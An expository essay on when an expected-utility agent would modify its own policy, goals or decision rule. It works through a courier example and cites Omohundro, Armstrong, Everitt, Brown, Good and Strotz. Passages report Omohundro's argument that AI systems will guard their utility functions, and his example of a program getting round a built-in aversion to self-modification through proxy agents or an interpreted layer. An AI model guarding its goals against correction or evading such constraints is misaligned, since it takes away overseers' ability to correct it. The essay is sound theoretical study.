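# When an Expected-Utility Agent That Acts on Observations Would Change Its Own Decision Procedure

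## Observations, policies and what counts as self-modification

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose between actions when it is uncertain of their outcomes. In the standard version, the agent assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes and has a *utility function*, which gives higher numbers to outcomes it prefers. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility.

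Agents usually learn something before they act, so their choices can be judged either before or after they learn it. Beforehand, an agent can compare whole plans of the form "on hearing this, do that". Afterwards, it has one piece of news and must pick one action. The two judgements often agree. When they don't, the agent has a reason, in advance and by its own standards, to keep its later self from choosing freely. A person would have to rely on habits, resolutions or locked cupboards, but a program that can access its own code can change it directly. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out that any agent with versatile actuators can in principle modify itself if it is part of the world it acts on.

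### A courier and a forecast

Each morning a courier hears a weather forecast and then takes either a van or a bicycle. The forecast is "rain" half the time and "dry" half the time, and each is right 80% of the time. On a rainy day the van is worth 6 to the courier and the bicycle 0. On a dry day the van is worth 4 and the bicycle 10.

The forecast is the courier's *observation*, a term for everything the agent has to go on when it acts, memory included. A *policy* is a complete plan that assigns an action to every possible observation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, set up their theory of self-modifying agents with the same two notions. The *prior* is the set of probabilities the agent has before the observation in question: for the courier, 0.4 for rain correctly forecast, 0.4 for a dry day correctly forecast, and 0.1 for each kind of mistake. The *beforehand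 value* of a policy is its expected utility, computed from that prior and from the utility function the agent has before observing. Write $\pi(o)$ for the action that policy $\pi$ assigns to observation $o$, and $w$ for the weather (or, in general, for whatever the agent is uncertain about and does not influence). Then

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{o,\,w}P(o,w)\;u(\pi(o),w).$$

For van on "rain" and bicycle on "dry" this comes to 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.8. Two observations and two actions make four policies in all:

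| On "rain" | On "dry" | Beforehand value |
|---|---|---|
| van | bicycle | 6.8 |
| van | van | 5.0 |
| bicycle | bicycle | 5.0 |
| bicycle | van | 3.2 |

A courier who ignores the forecast gets 5.0 at best, so listening to it is worth 1.8.

Because memory is part of the observation, learning does not count as a change of policy. Suppose the courier stops trusting the forecaster after a month of bad forecasts and takes the bicycle when the forecast is "rain". "Rain" with that month in memory is a different observation from "rain" without it, so a single policy can assign them different actions. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about Q-learning, a standard algorithm that revises its estimates of how good each action is from experience. Its choices in a given situation change over time, but the mapping from complete histories to actions stays fixed, so on their definition the algorithm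 never modifies itself.

A policy also differs from a *decision procedure*, the rule by which an agent arrives at its actions. Two couriers can have the same policy even if one works out expected utilities every morning and the other follows a card that says to take the van in rain and the bicycle in dry weather. The two rules that dominate the literature are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under CDT, an agent chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under EDT, it chooses the action that has the highest expected utility given that it takes that action. Both lead the courier to the same choice, because the choice of vehicle does not affect the weather or provide any evidence about it beyond the forecast. They can lead to different choices when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction.

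### What makes an action self-modifying

Suppose the courier also has a decision to make the evening before, which is whether to leave things alone or spend an hour drilling a reflex to take the van on hearing "rain". The drill is a *self-modifying action*, an action that fixes or changes what the agent will do at some other observation. Demski and colleagues represent this by giving each such action a list of the (observation, action) pairs it forces.

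To compare a policy that contains self-modifications with one that doesn't, they define the *effective policy*. They replace a self-modifying action with a dummy that looks the same from outside but alters nothing (their example is a robot that only pretends to use a soldering iron on its own circuits), and write the responses that the modification would have forced directly into the policy. They repeat this until no self-modifying actions remain. The resulting policy behaves outwardly just as the original did. The process must always end, and always with the same result, so they assume there are no pairs of modifications that race to overwrite each other and no loops that never settle.

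Let $\pi$ be the policy the agent would otherwise follow and $\pi'$ the effective policy that results from the modification. The agent prefers to modify itself exactly when $V(\pi')>V(\pi)$, where it computes both values using its current probabilities and utility function.

A courier who already takes the van on "rain" and the bicycle on "dry" has an expected utility of 6.8, and any change of response would lower it. A courier who stubbornly takes the bicycle every day has an expected utility of 5.0. The drill would raise this by 1.8, minus the disutility of the hour spent drilling. If that disutility is 2, the stubborn courier does better without the drill.

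The inequality is strict, so an agent does not prefer to switch between policies of equal value. "Always van" and "always bicycle" are both worth 5.0, so an agent that could choose only between them would have no reason either to switch or to refrain. A theorem that some agent "does not prefer" to modify itself therefore leaves open that it might do so out of indifference.

Whether an agent would modify itself also depends on which modifications are available. Suppose the only drill available to the stubborn courier is "on hearing 'dry', take the van". Adopting it would lower the value from 5.0 to 3.2, so the courier declines, even though the courier's current policy is far from the best one. Demski and colleagues include this dependence in their definition of trust. One moment of an agent trusts another if, given a stated set of possible modifications, the first does not prefer to modify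 the second. A claim that an agent will not modify itself therefore means little unless we know which modifications are available to it.

### Responses, goals and rules

The drill changes a single response. An agent might instead change its utility function, and so alter its behaviour at many observations at once, including ones nobody has thought about. Everitt and colleagues model the two cases separately. In the first model, each action combines something done in the world with a choice of the policy for the next step. In the second, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. The second model can reproduce any behaviour in the first, at least in the ordinary setting they start from. For any policy, there is a utility function that gives maximum utility when the latest action conforms to that policy and none otherwise, and an agent with that function will follow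 the policy. A courier who came to value van journeys for their own sake would act like one with the van drilled into both responses. But the drilled courier still likes dry days on the bicycle and might pay to have the reflex removed, whereas the converted one would resist being changed back.

An agent can also change its decision rule, which is how it gets from its utilities and probabilities to an action. For instance, it can keep both and replace CDT with EDT. In the courier's problem, this replacement doesn't change any response. A rewrite that computes the same answers faster doesn't either, and is worth having only for the time it saves. All this assumes *fairness*, which means that payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do and not on how it reaches its decisions. In an example from Demski and colleagues, a world that punishes agents for walking east is fair, since an agent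 can walk some other way, but a world that punishes them for being written in C++ is not.

An agent can often get the same result as self-modification without changing itself. A courier who chains up her bicycle and gives a colleague the key has bound herself. On a dry morning she will still judge the bicycle better, but she won't be able to take it. She could also hire a substitute and give him instructions, which amounts to building a successor, an agent that makes the decision in her place. A binding covers only situations the agent foresaw well enough to arrange for, while a successor or a rewritten self applies its own procedure to new ones. But the comparison of beforehand values works the same way for all three, because it depends only on the action taken at each observation and the utility lost in arranging it.

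For that reason, a ban on self-modification in the narrow sense would do little to stop an agent with a motive to change itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this point in a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). He imagines a program built to feel revulsion at changing its own code. If the change would serve its goals, he argues, the program would treat the revulsion as another problem to solve. It might build proxy agents to run the altered computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and make the changes there.

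### The claim that a maximiser leaves itself alone

A common view holds that an agent which already maximises expected utility will not want to change itself, or at least not its goals. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives an early and precise version of a related idea. It describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that doing so at once yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The initial code contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program, what its designers know of the environment, and the utility function, and a proof searcher uses them to test candidate rewrites. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search, so the first rewrite to pass is provably better than waiting for another. The machine is therefore designed to change its code, but it evaluates each change by the utility function it starts with. It must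 also pass over every improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove.

The best-known form of the argument, which concerns goals in particular, comes from Omohundro (2007), *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume the following year. A change to an agent's own software affects everything the agent does from then on. If the change improves its efficiency, the gain is permanent. If it alters the goal, even slightly, the agent may act badly by its present standards for the whole of its future. In his talk, Omohundro gives the example of a malicious arsonist who persuades a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted. Since the agent evaluates the change by its current goal before making it, it will refuse to change its goal. Omohundro concludes that such systems will want to state their utility functions explicitly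 and guard them.

He did not claim this without exception. The abstract speaks of "almost all systems", and the talk describes three cases in which an agent would want to alter its utility function, all of which arise because the function is physically stored somewhere in the world:

- The utility function refers to itself. If utility is the length of time for which the stored function has the value zero, the best course is to go and overwrite it.
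- The function takes up so much storage that deleting parts which will probably never matter is worth the risk.
- Other agents can inspect it. An agent that visibly acquires a taste for costly revenge may deter attacks that it would otherwise suffer. (Omohundro credits this one to Carl Shulman.)

Some philosophers reject the argument even for ordinary cases. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent that drops a goal has not thereby failed to take a required means to any goal it has. The agent has not failed at the goal while it still has it, and by the time it fails, it no longer has the goal. One reply in the online discussion of the paper uses their example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. According to the reply,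 she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue then and can see that it won't be. Southan grants that keeping a goal is usually useful and denies only that instrumental rationality requires it.

Much of this depends on what it means to have a goal. An agent that ranks its options by beforehand value, as defined above, uses its present utility function to evaluate the whole future, including the part in which it no longer has that function, so Marian presses the button. Omohundro's argument holds for such agents but does not automatically extend to everything one might describe as having a goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that some natural ways of writing down an agent's objective produce an agent that is willing to change that objective.

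### Armstrong's caveats

Stuart Armstrong, in *Closest stable alternative preferences*, calls it "almost a theorem" that an expected-utility maximiser is stable under self-modification and the creation of successors. The claim depends heavily on the conditions he lists.

1. The utility function must be "reasonable". Armstrong leaves the word undefined, but Omohundro's self-referring function is presumably the sort of thing he means to exclude.
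2. No other agent may care about the agent's internal structure, as opposed to its decisions. This is fairness again. A customer who paid a bonus to couriers that never calculate would give our courier a reason to switch to the card, though every delivery would stay the same.
3. The agent must be under no "social" pressure to turn itself into something different. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe what happens otherwise: an artificial agent might want a new utility function because it could then cooperate and bargain better.
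4. The agent's own limits must not affect its motivations. An agent short of time or memory may want a cheaper procedure even at some cost in accuracy.
5. Issues of self-trust and of acausal trade must not affect it in relevant ways. Self-trust is the question whether an agent can rely on the reasoning of its later versions. Acausal trade is a kind of bargain between parties that cannot influence or contact each other, and that rests on each one's reasoning about what the other would do.

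The list ends in "etc.", and a commenter on the post added a case in which the agent cannot tell whether a modification will work as intended. The agent might then accept some risk to its preferences for a large expected gain.

With these caveats, one half of the claim is nearly trivial. If the payoff depends only on the policy, and the agent will already follow the policy that has the highest value beforehand, no modification can do better. The other half, which needs proof, is that an agent that picks the best action at each observation will end up following that policy.

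### Approving a successor and being stable

Whether an agent would accept a copy of itself as its successor is a fairly weak test. A courier who is content with any arrangement worth at least 4.5 would let another courier with the same standard take over, since whatever that courier does will be worth at least 4.5. But she would agree just as readily to a strict maximiser, or to a machine that takes the van every day regardless, which is worth 5.0. Her way of choosing could therefore disappear at the first handover, even though she would accept a successor who shares it.

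*Reflective stability* requires more: an agent that can choose its successor or its own future procedure chooses one that behaves as it does itself. The courier who maximises has this property in the forecast problem, because only one policy reaches 6.8 and she will accept nothing less. Two results in the formal literature differ in the same way. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that, for a suitably defined agent, some optimal policy never modifies itself, but other policies that the agent rates equally highly may do so. Everitt and colleagues proved that for agents which foresee the effects of self-modification and judge them by their current utility function, every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications. The second result is the useful one for anyone who has to rely on such an agent, since Hibbard's leaves open which optimal policy the agent will follow.

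Some agents fail even the weak test. Demski and colleagues cite CDT in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has either filled a box or left it empty, depending on what it forecast the agent would choose. An agent that follows CDT would replace itself with one that does not, if it could do so early enough. A CDT agent also maximises expected utility in the causal sense, and Armstrong himself lists CDT among the sources of instability.

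## When acting on each observation agrees with the best policy

The missing half of Armstrong's claim is that taking the best action at each observation gives the best policy. The proof takes a few lines, but its assumptions need a longer discussion because each of them can fail.

### The sum over observations

The probability $P(o,w)$ of hearing forecast $o$ on a day with weather $w$ is the probability of the forecast, $P(o)$, times the probability of the weather given the forecast, $P(w\mid o)$. Write $U(a\mid o)$ for the expected utility of action $a$ once the agent has observed $o$:

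$$U(a\mid o)=\sum_{w}P(w\mid o)\,u(a,w).$$

The beforehand value of a policy then becomes

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{o}P(o)\,U(\pi(o)\mid o).$$

Each response $\pi(o)$ appears in exactly one term. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy of an agent that waits for the observation and then takes an action with the highest $U(a\mid o)$. For any policy $\pi$ and observation $o$, $U(\pi^*(o)\mid o)\ge U(\pi(o)\mid o)$. Multiplying both sides by $P(o)$, which is never negative, and summing over all observations gives $V(\pi^*)\ge V(\pi)$.

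The effective policy that results from any self-modification is one of the policies $\pi$ in this comparison, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

For the courier, the two forecasts are equally likely, and the expected utilities after hearing them are:

| Forecast | Probability | Van | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rain" | 0.5 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| "dry" | 0.5 | 4.4 | 8.0 |

She takes the larger number in each row and gets 0.5 × 5.6 + 0.5 × 8.0 = 6.8, the same value as comparing all four policies gave. She can therefore find the best policy by choosing the best action for each observation, without comparing whole policies.

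The converse is nearly true. A policy with the highest beforehand value must pick a best action at every observation with positive probability. An observation with probability zero adds nothing to the sum, so maximizing beforehand value doesn't determine what the agent should do if it makes that observation anyway.

### Several steps

Most agents act more than once. Suppose the courier can change vehicles at noon, at a cost of 1. Each half of the day carries half of the payoffs, the weather lasts all day, and by noon she can see what it is. She works backwards from the noon decision. If she has the bicycle in the rain, she should change, because the van is worth 3 − 1 = 2 for the afternoon and the bicycle is worth 0. If she has the van on a dry day, she should also change, because the bicycle is worth 5 − 1 = 4 and the van is worth 2. Otherwise she keeps what she has. Taking the van in the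 morning is therefore worth 6 in either weather, while taking the bicycle is worth 10 on a dry day and 2 on a wet one. The bicycle's expected value is 3.6 after "rain" and 8.4 after "dry", so she takes the van after "rain" and the bicycle after "dry". The expected value of this plan is 7.2.

This procedure is *backward induction*. The courier might have to choose in ten situations, two in the morning and eight at noon, with one noon situation for each combination of forecast, vehicle and weather. She has two actions in each situation, and so 1,024 complete policies, but backward induction finds the best one in ten comparisons.

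The one-step argument extends to any finite number of steps. Starting from any policy, we can replace its responses at the last step with the best ones, given everything the agent remembers by then, without lowering the policy's value. We then treat the resulting values as the payoffs of the step before, improve the responses there, and continue back to the start. The result is the policy the agent would follow by choosing the best response at each step, so that policy is at least as good as the original. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, states the result in terms of *dynamic consistency*, which means that after an observation the agent still chooses what it preferred beforehand for that case. An expected-utility maximiser is dynamically consistent if it updates its beliefs by conditional probability and its attitude to risk does not change.

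The courier's morning choice affects what she observes at noon, since she will be either in a van or on a bicycle. The argument still holds, because she counts this effect among the consequences of the morning choice. It would fail if what she would do in a given noon situation affected the morning, or affected days on which that situation never arises.

### What the proof assumes

1. *One utility function.* The same $u$ appears in every term. A courier who comes to dislike cycling whenever she hears "dry" will take the van, and by her tastes of the night before this lowers the value of her policy from 6.8 to 5.0.
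2. *Beliefs updated by conditional probability.* The weights in $U(a\mid o)$ come from the prior. An agent that uses other weights after observing may pick an action that lowers the original sum.
3. *No influence between observations.* A response at one observation changes neither the probability of that observation nor the payoffs after others. Suppose a client pays 10 on "dry" mornings to any courier he expects to cycle on "rain". Cycling every day is then worth 10, but a courier who has just heard "rain" still does better in the van. Or suppose a client offers a contract only to couriers who, he predicts, won't pad the bill. Once she has the contract, padding pays, but a courier who would pad never gets the offer.
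4. *Perfect recall.* The agent remembers what it has observed and done. If it can face the same observation twice without knowing which time it is, a single response enters the sum in two places, and the agent can't choose it for each place separately.
5. *Fairness.* Payoffs depend only on the policy, since otherwise two couriers with the same policy could have different expected utilities.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) observe that when an agent remembers everything, being allowed to change its strategy midway makes no difference. It matters a great deal in some problems with forgetting. Battigalli (1997), commenting on their work, stresses that in such problems the agent may not keep to the best plan, even though its preferences over outcomes never change.

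The proof also assumes that the agent evaluates a policy by a probability-weighted sum. Siniscalchi shows what can happen when an agent doesn't, using an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are amber, and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. The agent evaluates each bet by assuming the proportions least favourable to that bet. It wins a prize if the ball drawn is green. Otherwise, it learns that the ball isn't green and must bet on amber or blue for the same prize. Beforehand, it prefers to plan on blue, because blue and green together always make up 60 balls, while amber and green might make up only 30. Once it learns that the ball isn't green, it prefers amber, because there might be no blue balls. It would therefore pay beforehand to be held to blue, even though its utilities are constant and it never forgets.

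### Beliefs that fit together

An agent that maximises expected utility at every observation can still have a motive to bind itself if it foresees that its beliefs will go wrong before it acts. Suppose the courier hears "dry" and ends up 70% sure of rain, when by her own prior she should be 20% sure. The van now looks better to her, at 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 against 3.0 for the bicycle. Since she also takes the van on "rain", her policy is worth 5.0. If she foresees this the night before, she would sacrifice up to 1.8 units of utility to have someone lock away the van whenever the forecast is "dry". On hearing "dry" in the morning, she would resent the lock, because she would correctly calculate from her mistaken beliefs that the van was better.

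Her mistake matters only because it changes what she does. With these payoffs, the van becomes the better choice once her probability of rain exceeds one half. A courier who hears "dry" and ends up 40% sure of rain is also mistaken, but she still cycles and places no value on a lock. With other payoffs, the same mistake could lead her to the worse choice. If the van were worth 8 on dry days instead of 4, she would take it at 40%, but she would cycle at the correct 20%.

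The courier is mistaken by the standard of her own prior, but not necessarily by the facts. If the forecaster were a fraud, a courier who ignored "dry" might earn more. A courier who trusts the forecaster beforehand would still pay to be bound to take the bicycle, because she can judge her later beliefs only by her current ones.

An agent can partly check beforehand whether its later beliefs will fit its present ones. If it updates by conditional probability, the average of its possible later probabilities equals its present probability. For the courier and rain, this average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The mistaken courier would average 0.75, so she could notice the night before that she expects to become more confident of rain. An agent can pass this test and still update wrongly. A courier who treats every forecast as its opposite, and ends up 20% sure of rain after "rain" and 80%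 sure after "dry", also averages 0.5, but her policy is worth only 3.2.

Both couriers violate a stricter condition called *Reflection*. It requires that an agent's present probability for a proposition, on the supposition that the agent will later have a certain probability function, equal the probability that function assigns to the proposition. The courier who reverses forecasts now thinks rain only 20% likely on the supposition that she will later be 80% sure of it. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, denies that rational agents must always satisfy Reflection. His example is a person who knows that after ten drinks she would be sure she could drive safely. She is right not to defer to that opinion now and is hardly irrational for expecting it, but she has a good reason to hand over her keys before she starts drinking.

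In 1976 Peter M. Brown proved the general result that conditioning maximises expected utility. *Bayesian epistemology III* (Pettigrew, 2012) presents it in a form close to the proof above. The agent knows that it will learn exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive propositions. It chooses in advance a rule that specifies what its new probabilities will be after learning each proposition, and it will then take the available action with the highest expected utility by those probabilities. The available actions may depend on which proposition it learns. Brown's theorem is that, by the agent's present probabilities, no rule has a higher expected utility than conditioning.

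This follows from the sum over observations. An agent that updates by conditional probability and then maximises expected utility follows a policy that is best at every observation, so no other updating rule can yield a better policy. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) explains that conditioning is strictly better than another rule if, at some possible observation, the conditioning agent has a unique best action and the other rule leads to a different one. An agent that does not know which choices it will face therefore has a reason to get its beliefs exactly right, not just close enough for its current decision.

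Maher points out that Brown's theorem covers only cases in which the agent is sure which probabilities it would end up with after each thing it might learn. This limit matters for an agent worried about its own malfunctions. Maher considers a drug that makes the taker certain how a coin has landed, though she can't tell in advance whether she will be certain of heads or of tails. A bookmaker pays $1 for a correct guess and takes $2 for a wrong one. Without the drug, she doesn't bet. If she took it, she would bet confidently, and by her current probabilities her expected loss is 50 cents. Brown's theorem doesn't apply because all she learns is that she took the drug, which could leave her certain of either outcome.

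Maher proves a more general theorem that does. Other things being equal, a change of belief that violates Reflection never has higher expected utility than one that satisfies it. This requires, among other things, that the agent gets no reward for the belief itself and would learn at least as much from the change that satisfies Reflection. Maher gives a case where the second condition fails. The taker of the bet can talk to Persi. She thinks he is 90% likely to know how the coin will land, but she would become completely certain of whatever he told her. Despite this overreaction, talking to him is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and not talking is worth nothing. So an agent can reasonably prefer a somewhat faulty way of learning to not learning at all.

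### Betting against other updating rules

Paul Teller published an older argument for updating by conditional probability in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis. Like other *Dutch book* arguments, it describes a set of bets that guarantees a loss, in this case for an agent who updates differently. Here the bookmaker offers the bets at different times.

The courier who becomes 70% sure of rain on hearing "dry" can serve as the victim, if she values money in proportion to its amount. The evening before, a bookmaker offers her two deals that she considers fair:

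- She sells him, for 0.20, a ticket that pays 1 if the day is rainy. The sale lapses if the forecast is "rain".
- She pays 0.25 for a ticket that pays 0.50 if the forecast is "dry".

If the forecast is "rain", she loses the 0.25 and there are no more bets. If it is "dry", the bookmaker offers to sell her a rain ticket just like the one he holds, for 0.70. She is now 70% sure of rain, so she considers this price fair too. The payouts on the two rain tickets cancel out, leaving her with a loss of 0.50 on the tickets and a gain of 0.25 on the forecast. She therefore loses 0.25 whatever the forecast and the weather. If the courier had become less confident of rain than she should, the bookmaker would reverse the bets on rain. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a similar set of three wagers in which the agent is certain to lose two cents.

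To guarantee the agent a loss, a bookie needs to know her updating rule in advance, and she has to accept every deal that looks fair when he offers it. Dmitri Gallow notes in a 2019 abstract listed on PhilArchive that the theorems connecting conditioning with immunity from sure loss also need substantial assumptions about which evidence the agent might acquire.

The main objection is that an agent who sees the last bet coming will decline the earlier ones. Maher, who says Isaac Levi made the point first, shows this with the drinker's bets. Taken alone, the opening bet has an expected utility of one half. When she takes account of the bet she will accept when drunk, the opening bet is worth −1, so she turns it down and loses nothing. Maher compares the later bet to a tax. Someone who thinks rain is 50% likely can refuse an even bet on it if she must pay tax on winnings and can't deduct losses.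 If the drinker isn't sure that the second offer will come, accepting the first may be reasonable, but then she isn't certain to lose.

The objection rebuts the charge of irrationality, but a courier who looks ahead still has a motive to change herself. Suppose the bookmaker adds a gift of 0.10 to the evening deals. If she accepts them and then buys the morning ticket, she ends up 0.15 poorer. If she declines them, she gets nothing. If she could guarantee that she would refuse the morning ticket, the evening deals would be worth 0.10 to her, so she would pay up to 0.10 for that guarantee. Brown's argument establishes the same motive without a bookmaker, using only an ordinary choice between a van and a bicycle.

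### Free information

An agent might also protect itself from its later beliefs by not acquiring them. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never has reason to do this if it expects to handle information properly, because free information then cannot lower the expected utility of its decision. He was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. The probability that a horse will win may be one number given only the jockey's name and another given everything known about the race. The puzzle is why anyone should bet by the second number if both are correct relative to their evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of Good's answer to Hosiasson's 1931 paper and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

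Good compares an agent that chooses one action now with an agent that observes first and chooses afterwards. In the notation used here, his theorem is

$$\sum_{o}P(o)\,\max_{a}U(a\mid o)\;\ge\;\max_{a}\sum_{o}P(o)\,U(a\mid o).$$

The left side is the value of choosing after the observation (6.8 for the courier), and the right side is the value of choosing without it (5.0). The inequality holds because ignoring the observation means following a policy that takes the same action after every observation, and the best policy is at least as good as any of those. The two sides are equal only if one action is best after every observation that might occur.

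Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out assumptions that Good left unstated. Gathering the information must not change the situation itself. In a film Skyrms recalls, Costello has to keep a match dry and tests it by lighting it, so it is already used up when it is needed. The agent must also be certain that it will update by conditional probability and then choose the best action. A prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows has no use for the experiment. The courier who reverses forecasts is in the same position. She would get 5.0 without a forecast and gets 3.2 with one, so earplugs would be worth up to 1.8 to her, and a repair that let her use the forecast properly would be worth up to 3.6.

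Paul Graves showed that Good's result still holds when the agent is left uncertain about what it observed, under a suitable rule for such partial changes in belief. For example, the courier might hear the forecast over a crackling radio and become only more confident that it was "rain". Skyrms generalises further and drops almost every assumption about the source of the new beliefs. He still requires a version of Reflection, namely that the agent regards the coming change of belief as learning.

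Some failures don't involve mistaken updating. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who must choose between a crime novel and a biography and can first read a plot summary that names the villain. The summary would spoil the novel, so she rationally refuses free information. One can regard the spoiling as a hidden drawback of reading the summary, but the case also reveals a difficulty in describing what she learns. She would still enjoy the novel if the butler did it, but not if she *knows* that he did. An exact description of an observation must therefore include the fact that the agent has made it, and the possible observations then no longer divide up the ways the world might be if she never looks.

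Good's theorem also depends on the decision rule. Skyrms imagines that the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and that the predictor remains accurate for agents who get this offer. An EDT agent will presumably refuse, because it expects that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Bradley and Steele examine several existing decision rules for agents with imprecise beliefs in *Can free evidence be bad?* and conclude that the theorem does not extend to such agents.

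### Payment for tastes

Fairness is the assumption least like the others. *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* gives an example of what it excludes. Your mother offers to pay for your lunch if you alter yourself to be so repelled by eating animals that you become a vegetarian. She can tell whether you are lying. In the story, you compare the two futures and decide you would rather keep your taste for meat and pay for lunch yourself.

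If she had offered to pay for anyone who orders vegetables, the money would depend on an act, and an agent could collect it without changing anything about itself. Under her actual offer, two people can order the same food at every meal for the rest of their lives, one because vegetables are cheap and one because meat disgusts him, and only the second gets a free lunch. They have the same policy but different payoffs, so the beforehand value is not a function of the policy, and the proof has nothing to maximise. The first person already orders the best food by his own standards, but he still has a motive to acquire the disgust.

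An agent can also be rewarded in this way for its beliefs. Maher imagines a superior being who gives eternal bliss to all and only those who are certain that pigs can fly, and a drug that produces this certainty. Taking the drug violates Reflection but is still the reasonable thing to do. The reward can even come from the agent's own conscience. The lunch story's author would not want to want to kill people, even if God guaranteed that the wish would never show outwardly. An agent that cares about its own mind in this way assigns different utilities to two minds that behave identically.

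A client who pays a courier according to what she *would* do if she observed "rain" is fair by this definition, because any courier with the same policy gets the same money. Fairness ensures that each policy has its own value, so policies can be compared to find the best one. That value splits into separate terms, which the agent can maximise one at a time, only under the further assumption that observations don't influence each other. Demski and colleagues think any theorem about agents that keep their properties needs some fairness assumption, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for keeping them.

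Small departures from fairness do only limited damage. Suppose that, besides the payoff from her policy, a courier can gain at most 0.5 from having one set of tastes or methods rather than another. If she already follows the best policy, no change to herself can gain her more than 0.5, and she would give up at most that much in deliveries to please whoever makes the offer. People rarely receive such offers, because they find it hard to change their tastes and even harder to prove that they have. According to the source of the lunch story, AI systems will probably be able to do both, and might therefore receive such offers now and then.

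## Preferences that change with the observation

Up to now the courier has kept one utility function whatever the forecast. Suppose that after each observation $o$ she instead maximises a function $u_o$ that may differ from the one she held the night before, while her probabilities still follow her prior. If any menu of actions might turn up after $o$, her choices will always match her earlier wishes only if, for every outcome $x$,

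$$u_o(x)=\alpha_o\,u(x)+\beta_o,\qquad \alpha_o>0.$$

In words, $u_o$ has to equal her earlier function up to a positive scale and a constant.

The condition is sufficient because the expected utility of any gamble under $u_o$ is $\alpha_o$ times its earlier expected utility plus $\beta_o$, so both functions rank all gambles alike. To see that it is also necessary, let the worst outcome be worth 0 to her and the best 10. An outcome worth 4 is then as good as a 40% chance of the best and otherwise the worst. Now suppose that after "dry" she values everything at the square root of its earlier utility. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but √4 is about 63% of √10, so it now takes a 63% chance of the best outcome to match the middling one. If she can choose between the middling outcome and a coin flip between the best and the worst, she prefers the flip the night before (5 against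 4) but the middling outcome in the morning (2 against 1.58). Whenever an outcome's utility changes relative to the best and the worst, the matching probability changes too, and she changes her mind about a gamble whose chance of the best outcome lies between the old and new values. If no outcome's relative utility changes, the two functions differ only in scale and constant.

She has more leeway when fewer menus are possible. If she only ever chooses between the van and the bicycle, a new distaste for cycling after "dry" makes no difference until it exceeds 3.6, the amount by which the bicycle was ahead.

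### When beliefs and utilities trade off

The condition takes the courier's probabilities as given and concerns only her utilities. That works if an outcome is worth the same to her in every state of the world. If its worth depends on the state, her choices don't determine her probabilities and utilities separately, because only the products $P(w\mid o)\,u(a,w)$ enter the sum she maximises. Doubling the probability of a state relative to the others and halving the utilities in it leaves all her choices unchanged.

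The courier who becomes 70% sure of rain on hearing "dry" values the van at 5.4 and the bicycle at 3.0. Another courier keeps the correct 20% chance of rain but comes to care 3.5 times as much about rainy days and 0.375 times as much about dry ones. For her, the van is worth 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 5.4 and the bicycle 0.8 × 3.75 = 3.0. The two couriers will agree on every menu, so it makes no practical difference whether we say that "dry" has distorted a courier's beliefs or her concerns.

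Two such distortions can also cancel each other. Suppose a courier becomes 70% sure of rain and at the same time comes to care correspondingly less about rainy days and more about dry ones. She gets 4.4 for the van and 8.0 for the bicycle, so she chooses the bicycle, as her prior recommends, and has no reason to bind herself. Dynamic consistency therefore requires the products of probability and utility to stay the same, up to a common positive scale and a constant for each state that doesn't depend on the action. The rest of this section holds the probabilities fixed and varies only the utilities.

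### Tastes that shift with the date

Anna, a courier, has the usual utility function $u$ tonight, but she knows that on hearing "dry" she will care only about staying clean, which makes the van worth 1 and the bicycle 0. She will therefore always take the van. Under $u$, this is worth 5.0 instead of 6.8, so tonight she would give up as much as 1.8 in utility to prevent the change in her preferences.

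In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) analysed people in Anna's position for whom the relevant observation is the date. A person plans how to spread consumption over the years and weights each year's enjoyment by how far off it is, so the weights change as time passes. Strotz distinguishes this from caring about particular dates. Someone may put a high value on champagne next 26 September because it is her birthday, and that value need not change as the day approaches. But if she values the champagne less because it is far away, its value to her will probably change as the day gets closer.

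Suppose the weights are 1 for this year, 0.5 for next year and 0.4 for the year after. In 1956 she compares a treat worth 8 in 1957 with one worth 12 in 1958. The first comes to 4.0 and the second to 4.8, so she plans to wait. In 1957 the early treat comes to 8 and the later one to 6, so she takes the early one, although she has learned nothing new. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 she would have favoured the early treat in both years, by 4 to 3 and then by 8 to 6. Strotz proves that she is guaranteed to keep to such a plan only if the weights fall at a constant rate. His reason is the condition above in another form: each later set of weights must be a positive multiple of the earlier one, not just put the years in the same order.

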